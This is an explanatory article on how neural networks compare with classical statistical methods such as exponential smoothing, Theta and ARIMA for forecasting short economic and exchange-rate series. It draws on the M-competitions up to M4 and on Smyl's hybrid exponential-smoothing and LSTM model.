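# Deep learning against classical statistical models on short macroeconomic and exchange-rate series, and what the M4 and M5 competitions showed

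## Short economic series, classical models and how forecasts are scored

Economic forecasters predict quantities such as inflation, output, employment and exchange rates from their past values, recorded in order as a time series with one value per month, quarter or year. For most of the field's history they have used statistical models with a handful of coefficients. Since the 1990s researchers have compared these with neural networks, which have thousands or millions. The largest public comparisons are the M-competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. The organisers give entrants the early part of many series and hold back the rest for them to forecast. M4, in 2018, covered 100,000 series from business, economics, finance and demography, while M5, in 2020, covered daily sales at the American retailer Walmart.

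A neural network can forecast worse than a very simple method because the series has too few observations to estimate the network's weights reliably, and more data helps with this. It can also do worse because the series is almost impossible to predict from its own past, in which case no model gains much, however large its training set.

### How short the series are

US data are plentiful by economic standards. Most monthly series macroeconomists use begin in 1959, which gives about 815 observations by late 2026. A quarterly series starting in the same year has about 270. The major currencies have floated since 1973, so a monthly exchange-rate series has about 645.

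M4's series are much shorter. The shortest histories available to entrants had 13 yearly, 16 quarterly or 42 monthly values, according to Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*. Häußer (2026), in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, reports average histories of about 92 quarterly and 216 monthly observations. The yearly average is about 31, after subtracting the six held-back values from the total length reported in *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021).

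| Frequency | Number of series | Periods to forecast | Shortest history | Average history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 | about 31 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 | about 92 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 | about 216 |

A few very long series pull these averages up; the longest monthly one has 2,794 values. Häußer found that 28,820 of the monthly series and 10,950 of the quarterly ones span no more than 20 years. The Institute For the Future's *M4 Competition* (2018), a University of Nicosia announcement, lists 19,402 macroeconomic and 24,534 financial series.

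### Classical models

Here, y(t) is the value of a series in period t, T is the last observed period, and F(h) is the forecast for period T+h. The horizon h is the number of periods from T to the period being forecast.

The last-value forecast is F(h) = y(T). No forecast has a smaller expected squared error if the series is a random walk, y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) is a shock that nothing in the past helps to predict. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season of the latest year. With m periods in a year, F(h) = y(T+h−m) for horizons up to one year, and longer horizons reuse the same year's values.

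Naive2, the benchmark in M4, forecasts the last observed value, adjusted for seasonality. The method divides the series by a one-year moving average, averages the resulting ratios for each season to get a seasonal factor s, and forecasts F(h) = y(T) × s(T+h) / s(T). It adjusts only if the correlation between values a year apart passes a significance test. Castle and colleagues point out that the test assumes no correlation at shorter lags, which most economic series violate, so it detects seasonality too often.

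Simple exponential smoothing replaces the latest value with a running level. Each period the level moves part of the way towards the new observation:

L(t) = L(t−1) + a × (y(t) − L(t−1)), with a between 0 and 1

Simple exponential smoothing forecasts the latest level, F(h) = L(T), at every horizon. An observation j periods old has the weight a(1−a)^j, so older observations count less. At a = 1 the method is the last-value forecast, while a small a averages over a long stretch, which helps when much of each month's movement is noise. Holt's version adds a slope b, updated in a similar way, and forecasts F(h) = L(T) + h × b(T). A damped trend shrinks the slope at each further step, so the forecast flattens out at long horizons.

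The Theta method also extrapolates cautiously. The version M4 used as a benchmark fits a straight line with slope s through the whole history, subtracts half of that trend, applies simple exponential smoothing to what remains, and adds the half-trend back: F(h) = L(T) + (s/2) × (T+h−1), where L is now the level of the half-detrended series. To find out why this works so well, Castle and colleagues built a simpler variant that starts from the last value, adds half of the average past change for each period ahead, and makes one constant correction based on the latest forecast error. Applied to logarithms, it had smaller errors than Theta on the yearly, quarterly and monthly series of the earlier M3 competition. Theta is therefore close to a last-value forecast that continues half the past trend.

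An AR(1) model is a regression of a series on its own previous value, y(t) = c + ρ × y(t−1) + e(t). When ρ lies between 0 and 1, the forecast returns towards the long-run mean μ = c/(1−ρ):

F(h) = μ + ρ^h × (y(T) − μ)

After three periods, an eighth of the current gap from the mean remains if ρ = 0.5, and 94% remains if ρ = 0.98. At ρ = 1 and c = 0 the model is a random walk. Castle and colleagues estimated ρ for the logarithm of every M4 series and found values clustered near 1 at all frequencies. So at short horizons an AR(1) forecast of a typical economic series differs little from the last observed value, and a model has to find some pattern in the changes to do better.

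Even two coefficients are hard to estimate on a short sample. By a standard approximation, least squares underestimates the autoregressive coefficient ρ by about (1+3ρ)/T on average, where T is the number of observations. If ρ is 0.95 and T is 40, the estimate averages about 0.85, and the forecast returns to the mean much too fast.

ARIMA models generalise all of this. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model differences the series d times, then regresses the result on p of its own past values and q past forecast errors. With d = 1 the equation for the change Δy(t) = y(t) − y(t−1) is

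Δy(t) = c + ρ₁Δy(t−1) + … + ρₚΔy(t−p) + e(t) + θ₁e(t−1) + … + θ_q e(t−q)

The forecaster runs the equation forward with future errors set to zero and adds the predicted changes to y(T). ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant is the random walk, and ARIMA(0,1,1) gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing when θ₁ = a − 1.

Models of several variables at once start from the vector autoregression (VAR), in which each variable depends on past values of all of them. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, note that a VAR with p variables and L lags has p²L coefficients. With twenty monthly variables and twelve lags, that is 4,800 coefficients, or 240 per equation, to estimate from about 815 months of US data. A Bayesian VAR keeps the full system but pulls its coefficients towards a simple prior, usually that each variable follows a random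 walk. A factor model summarises a large panel of series by a few common movements and forecasts from those.

### Neural networks, local models and global models

A neural network used for forecasting is a flexible function that takes the last L observations and returns forecasts for the next H periods. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Fitting the network means cutting the history into windows of L+H consecutive values and adjusting the weights in small steps until the average forecast error over those windows stops falling. Some networks return only the next value and use their own forecast as an input for the following step (recursive forecasting). Others return all H values together (direct forecasting).

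A series of length T gives T−L−H+1 training windows, where L is the input length and H is the forecast horizon. M4's monthly series have a horizon of 18 months. With 36 months of input, the average series of 216 months gives 163 overlapping windows, and the shortest, with 42 months, gives none. A network with a single hidden layer of 32 units would have 1,778 parameters to fit to those 163 windows.

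That count applies to a local model, which a forecaster fits to one series. Classical models are normally local, so 48,000 monthly series need 48,000 separate ARIMA models. A global model has one set of weights, which the forecaster fits to many series at once, an approach the M-competition papers call cross-learning. One M4 entrant, whose code is public as *Convolutional neural networks for time series forecasting*, trained on all series of a given frequency together because a single series has too little data for a network. Pooling multiplies the training windows, and it helps to the extent that the series behave alike.

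A VAR uses the past of every variable as an input to each forecast, whereas a typical global model forecasts each series from its own past and shares only the weights. Global models also carry a risk that local models avoid. M4's histories end at different, undisclosed dates, so a network can train on one series using data from after another's history ends. Castle and colleagues warn that methods using the whole database may therefore produce forecasts that nobody could have made at the time.

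Neural networks can also be local. Häußer's echo state network has a recurrent layer with random, fixed weights and fits only a linear output layer to each series. On monthly M4 series of at most 20 years, it was about as accurate as ARIMA by MASE, one of the error measures below.

### Error measures

M4 combined two measures. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, divides each absolute error by the average of the actual and the forecast value:

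sMAPE = (200/H) × Σ |y(T+h) − F(h)| / (|y(T+h)| + |F(h)|), summed over h = 1, …, H

Despite its name, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) penalises forecasts that are too low slightly more than forecasts that are too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5 and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5. Adding a positive constant to a series also lowers its sMAPE, because the same absolute error becomes a smaller percentage of a higher level. M4's organisers added a constant to series with values below 10.

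Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). It divides the average absolute forecast error by the average absolute error that a naive forecast makes within the training data:

MASE = [(1/H) × Σ |y(T+h) − F(h)|] / [average of |y(t) − y(t−m)| over the history]

Here m is 12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly and 1 for yearly. Adding a constant to the series leaves MASE unchanged. A value above 1 does not mean that a method is worse than the last-value forecast, because the denominator averages errors m periods ahead, while the numerator averages errors over the whole horizon. On M4's yearly data, Naive2 itself has a MASE of 3.974. For a pure random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, which would give a MASE of about 1.8 over six years. Growth accounts for much of the rest.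 When a series grows by a roughly constant percentage, its early changes are small, and Castle and colleagues show that MASE then rises with the length of the history.

The overall weighted average, OWA, puts both measures on one scale relative to Naive2:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

M4 ranked point forecasts by their overall weighted average (OWA), the mean of a method's sMAPE and MASE after each is divided by the Naive2 score, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Over all 100,000 series, Naive2 had a sMAPE of 13.564 and a MASE of 1.912. One of the organisers' benchmarks, the plain average of simple, Holt and damped exponential smoothing, scored 12.555 and 1.663. The ratios are 0.926 and 0.870, and their mean is 0.898, so the benchmark was about 10% more accurate than Naive2 on this measure. Each error measure is averaged over all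 series before dividing, so series on which every method makes large errors have the most influence. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the total and dominate the result.

*Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* reports that the same benchmark scored 0.867 on yearly data and 0.978 on daily data. M4's daily series are its longest, with more than 2,300 observations on average, so a lack of data cannot explain the small gain. Castle and colleagues expected a small gain on the daily series because they regard them as largely financial and the random walk as very hard to beat there.

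M5 used a different measure, WRMSSE, which scales squared errors and weights each series by its sales value. Work on macroeconomic series and exchange rates mostly reports an error ratio:

error ratio = RMSE of the model / RMSE of the benchmark

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared forecast error. If a model's RMSE divided by a benchmark's is below 1, the ratio favours the model, but how much that means depends on the benchmark. Suppose a series is pure noise around a fixed mean, as some monthly growth rates nearly are. The error of a last-value forecast then includes the noise of both the latest month and the month being predicted, so its variance is twice what it would be if the forecast were the historical mean. Predicting the mean therefore gives a ratio of about 0.71 against the last-value benchmark, even though it predicts none of the noise. For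 a random walk, the last value is the best forecast available, so no model has a true ratio below 1 against it.

### Testing forecasts out of sample

A flexible model can fit its training data almost perfectly, so forecasters judge it on later data. In a rolling out-of-sample test, they fit the model on data up to some date, forecast the following periods, move the date forward, and repeat. The training window may expand to include all earlier data, or stay a fixed length by dropping the oldest values. Forecasters must use an earlier validation period to choose settings such as the number of lags or the size of a network, so that the test data don't influence the model.

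Chen and Wang tested models on three US monthly series from 1960 to 2024: inflation, growth in industrial production and the federal funds rate, the main US policy interest rate. They chose model settings using forecasts made between 2014 and 2018, refitted the models every December from 2019, and compared forecasts 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead with a benchmark that repeats the last value. The average ratio of model error to benchmark error was 0.795 for a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients and 0.926 for a small transformer, a network that weights past dates according to the recent data. A transformer that did best among 192 configurations in validation had a ratio of 0.987, or 1.052 without the 2020 forecasts. Two of the three series are noisy growth rates, for which the last value is a weak benchmark, so the regression's 20% gain probably overstates its accuracy. The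 study also used today's revised figures rather than data vintages, the numbers as first published.

Rankings of forecasting methods can change with the test period even in very large samples. Castle and colleagues moved the forecast date through the last twelve observations of the yearly series in M3 and M4. The ranking changed with the date, and the scores fluctuated about as much with M4's 23,000 series as with M3's 645.

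The usual check on whether a gain is more than chance is the test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each forecast date, take the difference between the squared errors of the two methods, d(t) = e₁(t)² − e₂(t)². If the methods are equally accurate, d averages zero in the long run. The test statistic is the average of d over its P forecast dates, divided by its standard error, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. At horizons above one period, forecasts from neighbouring dates cover overlapping stretches of time, so their errors are correlated. The squared standard error therefore includes the autocovariances γ of d up to lag h−1:

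variance of the average = [γ(0) + 2 × (γ(1) + … + γ(h−1))] / P

This variance is hard to estimate from few forecasts. Chen and Wang have 49 forecast dates at the twelve-month horizon, but only five of those forecasts do not overlap, and they present their comparison as descriptive and do not claim statistical significance. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a small-sample correction in 1997, which helps but does not fully make up for having so few forecasts.

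The test has another problem when one model is a special case of the other, as the random walk is of an AR(1). If the series is a random walk, the AR(1) still has to estimate its coefficients, and the estimation noise raises its squared errors. The standard critical values then make it too hard to show that the larger model has predictive content. In 2007, Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed an adjustment that subtracts an estimate of this noise from the larger model's squared errors before the comparison. The adjusted test checks for predictive content rather than forecast accuracy, and on a short sample a model can have predictive content and still forecast worse than the last value.

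## Before 2018: why simple methods were hard to beat

Until M4, most forecasting researchers believed that complicated methods rarely forecast economic and business series better than simple ones. Public comparisons since 1979 had supported this view. Exchange-rate economists had separately reached an even more pessimistic one. The neural networks tested before 2018 did little to change either view.

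### The first competitions

In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series. Hyndman's *M4 Forecasting Competition* describes their study as the first serious attempt at a large evaluation of forecasts. The most respected approach at the time was the Box-Jenkins procedure, in which an analyst studies how a series correlates with its own past, then chooses and checks an ARIMA model. Naive2 and simple exponential smoothing both forecast more accurately. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that they beat Box-Jenkins by 1.4 and 2.61 respectively, apparently in percentage points of mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error as a percentage of the actual value.

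Statisticians at the time called such results impossible, according to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) recall the argument that a simple method that is a special case of an ARIMA model cannot be more accurate than that model.

A general model always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as its special case does, but it can forecast new data less accurately because its extra coefficients have to be estimated. By a standard approximation, each estimated coefficient raises the expected squared error of a one-period forecast by 1/T of the noise variance, where T is the number of observations. With 50 observations, an ARIMA model with four more coefficients than simple exponential smoothing starts with about 8% more squared error, so its extra terms have to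 reduce the error by more than that to improve the forecast. The added error is larger still if the economy changes, since coefficients that fitted the past may no longer apply.

M1 was partly an answer to the critics. It had 1,001 series (181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly), of which 319 were macroeconomic. This time specialists ran the methods they knew, 24 including variants, and forecast 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead. Box-Jenkins took more than an hour per series, so the organisers let the specialist running it and two other entrants forecast only a sample of 111 series.

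Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, ranked forecasting methods on each series and compared their average ranks. Over all the data, none of the leading sophisticated methods differed significantly from simple exponential smoothing with a seasonal adjustment. Holt's method, which adds a trend to simple exponential smoothing, ranked about one place better than it on average on yearly data and slightly worse on monthly data.

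Sophisticated methods did best on macroeconomic series. Emanuel Parzen's autoregressive method had a MAPE of 11.2% on the 35 macroeconomic series in the smaller sample, against 18.2% for Rudolf Lewandowski's method. On the 33 series from individual firms, Lewandowski's method did better, with 13.7% against 18.4% for Parzen's. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that sophistication stops helping when a series is very noisy, as firm-level and monthly series tend to be. They also thought that some sophisticated methods extrapolated trends too far.

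In M1, the plain average of six methods was also more accurate than any of the six alone, and it beat a weighted average based on each method's past errors. Estimating the weights apparently added more noise than it removed. In preliminary work on series length, the organisers found no sign that longer histories improved the methods' relative performance. The methods had only a few coefficients, though, so we can't infer from this how a network with hundreds of weights would respond to more data.

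One criticism of M1 was that real forecasters have information beyond the series itself. M2 therefore gave five forecasters only 29 series, 23 from four companies and six macroeconomic, and let them question the companies and use their own judgement. They forecast 15 months ahead, received the actual figures a year later, and then forecast again. *The M2-competition* (1993) reports that accuracy differed little or not at all from M1. Six macroeconomic series were too few to detect a small gain from extra information about the economy.

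### M3 and the Theta method

The M3 competition, whose results Makridakis and Hibon published in 2000, compared 24 forecasting methods on 3,003 series. The International Institute of Forecasters lists 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 other series. It classes 731 of the 3,003 as macroeconomic and 308 as financial. The organisers wanted more neural-network researchers to take part, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. They required each series to have at least 14 observations if yearly, 16 if quarterly and 48 if monthly.

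The Theta method of Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos won the M3 competition, the largest up to that time. Their original description ran to several pages of algebra, but *Unmasking the Theta method* (Hyndman and Billah, 2001) showed that the method's forecasts are the same as those of simple exponential smoothing, a method from the 1950s, with a constant drift added.

The table shows the sMAPE of some M3 methods by horizon, using figures that Makridakis and colleagues reprinted in 2018. The last column is the average over all horizons.

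| Method | 1 period | 6 periods | 12 periods | 18 periods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.4 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 13.0 |
| Damped trend | 8.8 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
| Box-Jenkins (automatic) | 9.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| Automated neural network | 9.0 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 14.1 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 9.5 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| Holt | 9.0 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 14.6 |
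| Naive2 | 10.5 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 20.7 | 15.5 |

Theta's average error was 16% lower than Naive2's. The gap was 20% one period ahead and 12% at 18 periods. Theta's average error was also one percentage point, or 7%, lower than that of the automatic Box-Jenkins entry. Most methods had lower errors at 12 periods than at 6 because the yearly series stop at six periods and the quarterly ones at eight, leaving only monthly data at the longer horizons.

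Every method in the table beat Naive2 on M3, so the results do not support the strong claim that nothing beats a naive forecast. But methods of very different complexity scored within about 1.6 points of each other. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because Castle and colleagues found that rankings on M3's yearly series change with the forecast date.

### Exchange rates against the last observed value

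In the competitions, simple methods clearly improved on the naive forecast. Exchange rates are harder, because even models with good economic reasoning behind them have failed to do so. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff published a test of the main exchange-rate theories of the 1970s. All of them are versions of one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(i − i\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅B + a₆B\* + u

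Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m the logarithm of the money supply, y the logarithm of real income, i a short-term interest rate, π expected long-run inflation, B the cumulated trade balance and u an error. Asterisks mark foreign values. The flexible-price monetary model of Jacob Frenkel and John Bilson includes money, income and short-term interest rates. Rudiger Dornbusch and Jeffrey Frankel's model, in which goods prices adjust slowly, adds expected inflation. Peter Hooper and John Morton's version adds both expected inflation and the cumulated trade balances.

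Meese and Rogoff forecast the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted basket of currencies, at horizons from one to twelve months. Their monthly data ran from March 1973 to June 1981. Starting with forecasts from November 1976, they re-estimated each model as new data arrived. They also tried an autoregression, a vector autoregression and the forward rate, the price at which traders agree today to exchange currencies later. Using the last observed exchange rate as the forecast did as well as any of the estimated models.

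This was surprising because Meese and Rogoff had given the theories a large advantage. Someone forecasting the exchange rate a year ahead must also forecast next year's money supply and interest rates, but Meese and Rogoff used the values that actually occurred. The benchmark used only the latest exchange rate. Bad forecasts of the explanatory variables could not explain the models' failure, so the problem had to be in the equations or their coefficients.

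Short samples were one possible reason for the models' poor forecasts, since the earliest estimates used less than four years of data for up to seven coefficients. Meese and Rogoff tested this in a companion paper by taking coefficient values from theory and earlier studies instead of estimating them. The models still did not beat the last-value forecast at horizons within a year, although they did better at longer ones. Estimation error therefore did not fully explain the failure at short horizons, which is consistent with exchange rates being close to a random walk.

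Later researchers looked for conditions under which the theories work. In 1995 Nelson Mark reported that the gap between an exchange rate and the value implied by money and income helped predict its changes, particularly over three to four years. Lutz Kilian showed in 1999 that this evidence weakens considerably under more careful statistical tests. In 2005 Yin-Wong Cheung, Menzie Chinn and Antonio Garcia Pascual also tested theories from the 1990s and found that no model consistently beat the random walk. A specification that worked for one currency and period often failed for another.

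Barbara Rossi's 2013 survey *Exchange Rate Predictability* concluded that whether exchange rates can be predicted depends on the explanatory variables, horizon, sample period, model and test. She found predictability most often with a country's net foreign assets and with the variables in a Taylor rule, a formula that relates a central bank's interest rate to inflation and output. It was also more common in linear models with few estimated coefficients, which suggests neural networks would be at a disadvantage. The hardest benchmark to beat was a forecast that the exchange rate would stay at its last value.

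*Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later literature and concludes that models sometimes beat the random walk, but the gains come and go and rarely carry over to other currencies, horizons or error measures.

### Neural networks on the M3 series

By the late 1990s there were dozens of studies of neural-network forecasting, with mixed results. Most used only a few series, and many had no simple benchmark. M3's automated network did better than Naive2 but slightly worse than automatic Box-Jenkins, so Sven Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos organised a competition, NN3, to find out whether networks had improved. Its main dataset was 111 monthly series from M3, with an 18-month horizon. The comparison published in 2011 included 22 neural and other machine-learning entries and 11 statistical ones.

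No machine-learning entry beat Theta's sMAPE of 14.89. The best network, an echo state network of the type Häußer later applied to M4, scored 15.18, ahead of damped-trend smoothing at 15.90. However, it ranked only eleventh by MASE, with 1.25 against Theta's 1.13. Four of the new networks beat M3's automated network on sMAPE, so there had been some progress.

Crone and his co-organisers also found that the echo state network beat every other method on the short, seasonal series, which they considered the hardest group. This did not fit the usual belief about how much data neural networks need. Only the network's output weights are fitted, so it has fewer coefficients to estimate than an ordinary network of the same size, which may be why it did well on short series.

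Makridakis and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2018. They began it after failing to get the details they needed to replicate a paper that reported remarkably accurate neural network forecasts of stock prices. They used 1,045 monthly M3 series with between 81 and 126 observations each. Nesreen Ahmed and colleagues had used the same series in 2010 to rank eight machine-learning methods, but without any statistical benchmark. Makridakis's team added eight statistical methods and two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one period to the next. They fitted every model to one series at a time and held back its last 18 months for testing.

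The statistical methods were more accurate in the one-month-ahead test. The six best had sMAPEs between 7.12 and 7.25. The best machine-learning method, a neural network with a Bayesian penalty on large weights, scored 8.17, and a standard network with one hidden layer scored 8.39. Naive2, at 8.58, beat the other eight machine-learning methods. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design popular at the time, came last with 11.67.

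Makridakis and colleagues then tested the two best networks over the full 18 months. The table shows each network's recursive version, which was its most accurate on average.

| Method | sMAPE, months 1–6 | 7–12 | 13–18 | MASE, months 1–6 | 7–12 | 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.93 | 11.08 | 13.84 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Theta | 8.96 | 10.53 | 13.19 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Damped trend | 8.96 | 10.63 | 13.46 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
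| Simple exponential smoothing | 9.17 | 10.85 | 13.77 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Bayesian neural network | 9.39 | 12.08 | 14.80 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| Standard neural network | 9.53 | 12.34 | 15.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Naive2 | 10.78 | 12.46 | 15.08 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 1.35 |

The paper concluded that the statistical methods were better on both measures at all horizons. That is true of the best ones, such as ARIMA, which beat both networks in every column of the results table, but not of all eight. The Bayesian network had a lower average MASE (0.93) than simple exponential smoothing (0.97), Holt's method (0.94) and Naive2 (1.05), and was almost level with the damped trend (0.92). The networks did much worse on sMAPE, where the Bayesian network's error was 5% above Theta's in the first six months and 15% above it in the next six.

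The M3 series were partly predictable. Theta's average sMAPE was 15% lower than Naive2's. The Bayesian neural network achieved only about a third of Theta's improvement over Naive2 on sMAPE, but about four-fifths on MASE. A better way of fitting the networks could still have closed the gap with Theta on these series. For exchange rates, the last-value forecast is already about as good as any alternative.

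The in-sample errors suggest overfitting. The standard network fitted the training data more closely than ARIMA did, with a scaled squared error of 2.11 against 2.59, but its one-month forecasts were worse. The three methods with the closest fit were among the least accurate at forecasting.

Each network had very little training data. The standard network took up to five past values as inputs and, with five, had 11 hidden units and 78 weights. Once the last 18 months were removed, each series provided 58 to 103 training windows. A direct version with 18 outputs had 282 weights and only 41 to 86 windows. This version's average sMAPE was 13.49, worse than Naive2's 12.77.

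The authors chose how to prepare the data by comparing the standard network's accuracy on the 18 held-back test months, which gave the networks an advantage. Removing seasonality mattered most, cutting the network's one-month sMAPE from 9.15 to 8.16. The lowest one-month sMAPE from any combination of steps was 7.96, still worse than every statistical method except Naive2.

The main objection to the 2018 comparison is that every network had to learn from a single short series. Makridakis and colleagues accepted that proper training may be difficult or even impossible on short business series, and suggested grouping similar series and developing methods for each group. If the networks were limited by too little data, global models, which train on many series at once, should do better. Researchers spent the next few years testing this, starting with M4.

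## The M4 competition of 2018

M4 let forecasters test whether a method does better when it learns from many series at once. Makridakis's group at the University of Nicosia ran it from 1 January to 31 May 2018 and offered €27,000 in prizes. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports 248 participants from 48 countries, of whom 50 submitted forecasts for all 100,000 series. The organisers added benchmarks, and Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) compared 61 methods in their final analysis.

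### Design

Entrants received the series without names or dates. For each one they knew only its frequency and which of six domains it came from.

| Domain | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly, daily and hourly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic | 3,903 | 5,315 | 10,016 | 168 | 19,402 |
| Finance | 6,519 | 5,305 | 10,987 | 1,723 | 24,534 |
| Microeconomic | 6,538 | 6,020 | 10,975 | 1,588 | 25,121 |
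| Industry | 3,716 | 4,637 | 10,017 | 428 | 18,798 |
| Demographic | 1,088 | 1,858 | 5,728 | 34 | 8,708 |
| Other | 1,236 | 865 | 277 | 1,059 | 3,437 |
| All | 23,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

Macroeconomic and financial series make up 44% of the total. Entrants forecast 6 years, 8 quarters, 18 months, 13 weeks, 14 days or 48 hours ahead, depending on the frequency of the series. The organisers ranked point forecasts by OWA, where lower is better and Naive2 scores 1.

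M4 also scored prediction intervals, the ranges that should contain the actual value 95% of the time. For an interval from L to U, the score for one period is

(U − L) + 40 × (distance by which the actual value falls outside the interval)

The organisers averaged this over the horizon and divided it by the denominator of MASE. Lower scores are better. If the interval runs from 90 to 110 and the actual value is 112, the score before scaling is 20 + 40 × 2 = 100. An interval five times as wide that contained the value would also score 100. The organisers also reported how far each method's coverage was from 95%.

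### Results

The main benchmark, Comb, was the plain average of three exponential smoothing methods, and its sMAPE was 12.555. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and scored 11.374, 9.4% lower. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) reported in their initial results that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than Comb, and five did worse than Naive2. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) lists the six entries' places as 23, 37, 38, 48, 54 and 57 out of 60.

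The table shows the best entry of each kind, using scores that Oreshkin and colleagues reprinted. "Other" covers the weekly, daily and hourly series.

| Measure | Entry | Place | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWA | Best pure machine learning | 23 | 0.859 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.991 | 0.915 |
| OWA | Best pure statistical | 8 | 0.788 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.861 |
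| OWA | Runner-up | 2 | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.914 | 0.838 |
| OWA | Winner | 1 | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.821 |
| sMAPE | Best pure machine learning | 23 | 14.397 | 11.031 | 13.973 | 4.566 | 12.894 |
| sMAPE | Best pure statistical | 8 | 13.366 | 10.155 | 13.002 | 4.682 | 11.986 |
| sMAPE | Runner-up | 2 | 13.528 | 9.733 | 12.639 | 4.118 | 11.720 |
| sMAPE | Winner | 1 | 13.176 | 9.679 | 12.126 | 4.014 | 11.374 |

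The best pure machine-learning entry, by B. Trotta, had its best relative score on the yearly series, which are the shortest. Its yearly OWA of 0.859 was slightly better than Comb's 0.867. It fell behind Comb on the quarterly and monthly data, so short histories alone can't explain its overall result.

The best purely statistical entry came from N. Z. Legaki and K. Koutsouri, who improved the Theta method by first applying a Box-Cox transformation to the data. This replaces y with (y^λ − 1)/λ, which is close to a logarithm when λ is near 0 and leaves the shape of the series unchanged when λ = 1. When Castle and colleagues estimated λ for M4's yearly, quarterly and monthly series, most values were near 0 or 1, so the choice is mainly between logarithms and the original values. Their own simple method, which continues half the past trend in logarithms and makes one correction, had an OWA of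 0.865 when they scored it on M4 after the competition, well ahead of every pure machine-learning entry.

Smyl's entry and the runner-up also had the two most successful sets of prediction intervals, with coverage close to 95%. The University of Nicosia knew of no earlier method that had done this, because forecasters usually underestimate uncertainty considerably. One reason may be that large surprises are more common than the normal distribution implies. Castle and colleagues examined about 630,000 yearly and 2 million quarterly residuals from their own model. The normal distribution fitted them well within two standard deviations but understated how often more extreme values occurred.

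### Smyl's hybrid

In *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, Smyl (2020) uses exponential smoothing to track each series' level and seasonal pattern, and a shared neural network to predict where the series goes next. Training fits both parts at the same time.

For a monthly or quarterly series with m periods in a year, the smoothing part computes a level L and a seasonal factor s:

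L(t) = a × y(t)/s(t) + (1−a) × L(t−1)

s(t+m) = g × y(t)/L(t) + (1−g) × s(t)

The smoothing weights a and g lie between 0 and 1. The equations have no trend term, because the network supplies the trend. Each series has its own a, g and starting seasonal factors, so a monthly series has 14 parameters and a quarterly one has 6. Yearly series have no seasonal pattern and need only a.

The next step puts every series on the same scale. The program takes a window of recent values, divides each by the latest level in the window and by its seasonal factor, and takes the logarithm. The results are near zero whether the series is measured in tens or in millions, so one network can learn from all of them. Smyl rejected the common alternative of scaling each series to run from 0 to 1, because a series that grows from 100 to 110 would then look almost identical to one that grows from 100 to 200. The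 network also receives the series' domain.

The network's weights are the same for all the series it trains on. It is a stack of recurrent LSTM layers. Some layers are dilated, which means that they read their own state from several periods back instead of the latest one. The monthly network has four layers, which look back 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. For each horizon h the network returns a number n(h), and the forecast is

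F(h) = exp(n(h)) × L(T) × s(T+h)

If the level is 200, next December's seasonal factor is 1.05 and the network returns 0.02, the December forecast is 1.0202 × 200 × 1.05, or about 214. If the network returned zero at every horizon, the forecasts would match those of seasonal exponential smoothing without a trend. The network therefore starts from a reasonable forecast and only has to learn how series tend to move away from it.

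Training adjusts the shared weights and the per-series parameters together, in small steps, to reduce forecast errors. This changes the levels and seasonal factors, so the program recomputes the scaled data on every pass. Forecasters usually remove seasonality only once, before training, with a procedure that doesn't depend on the forecasts.

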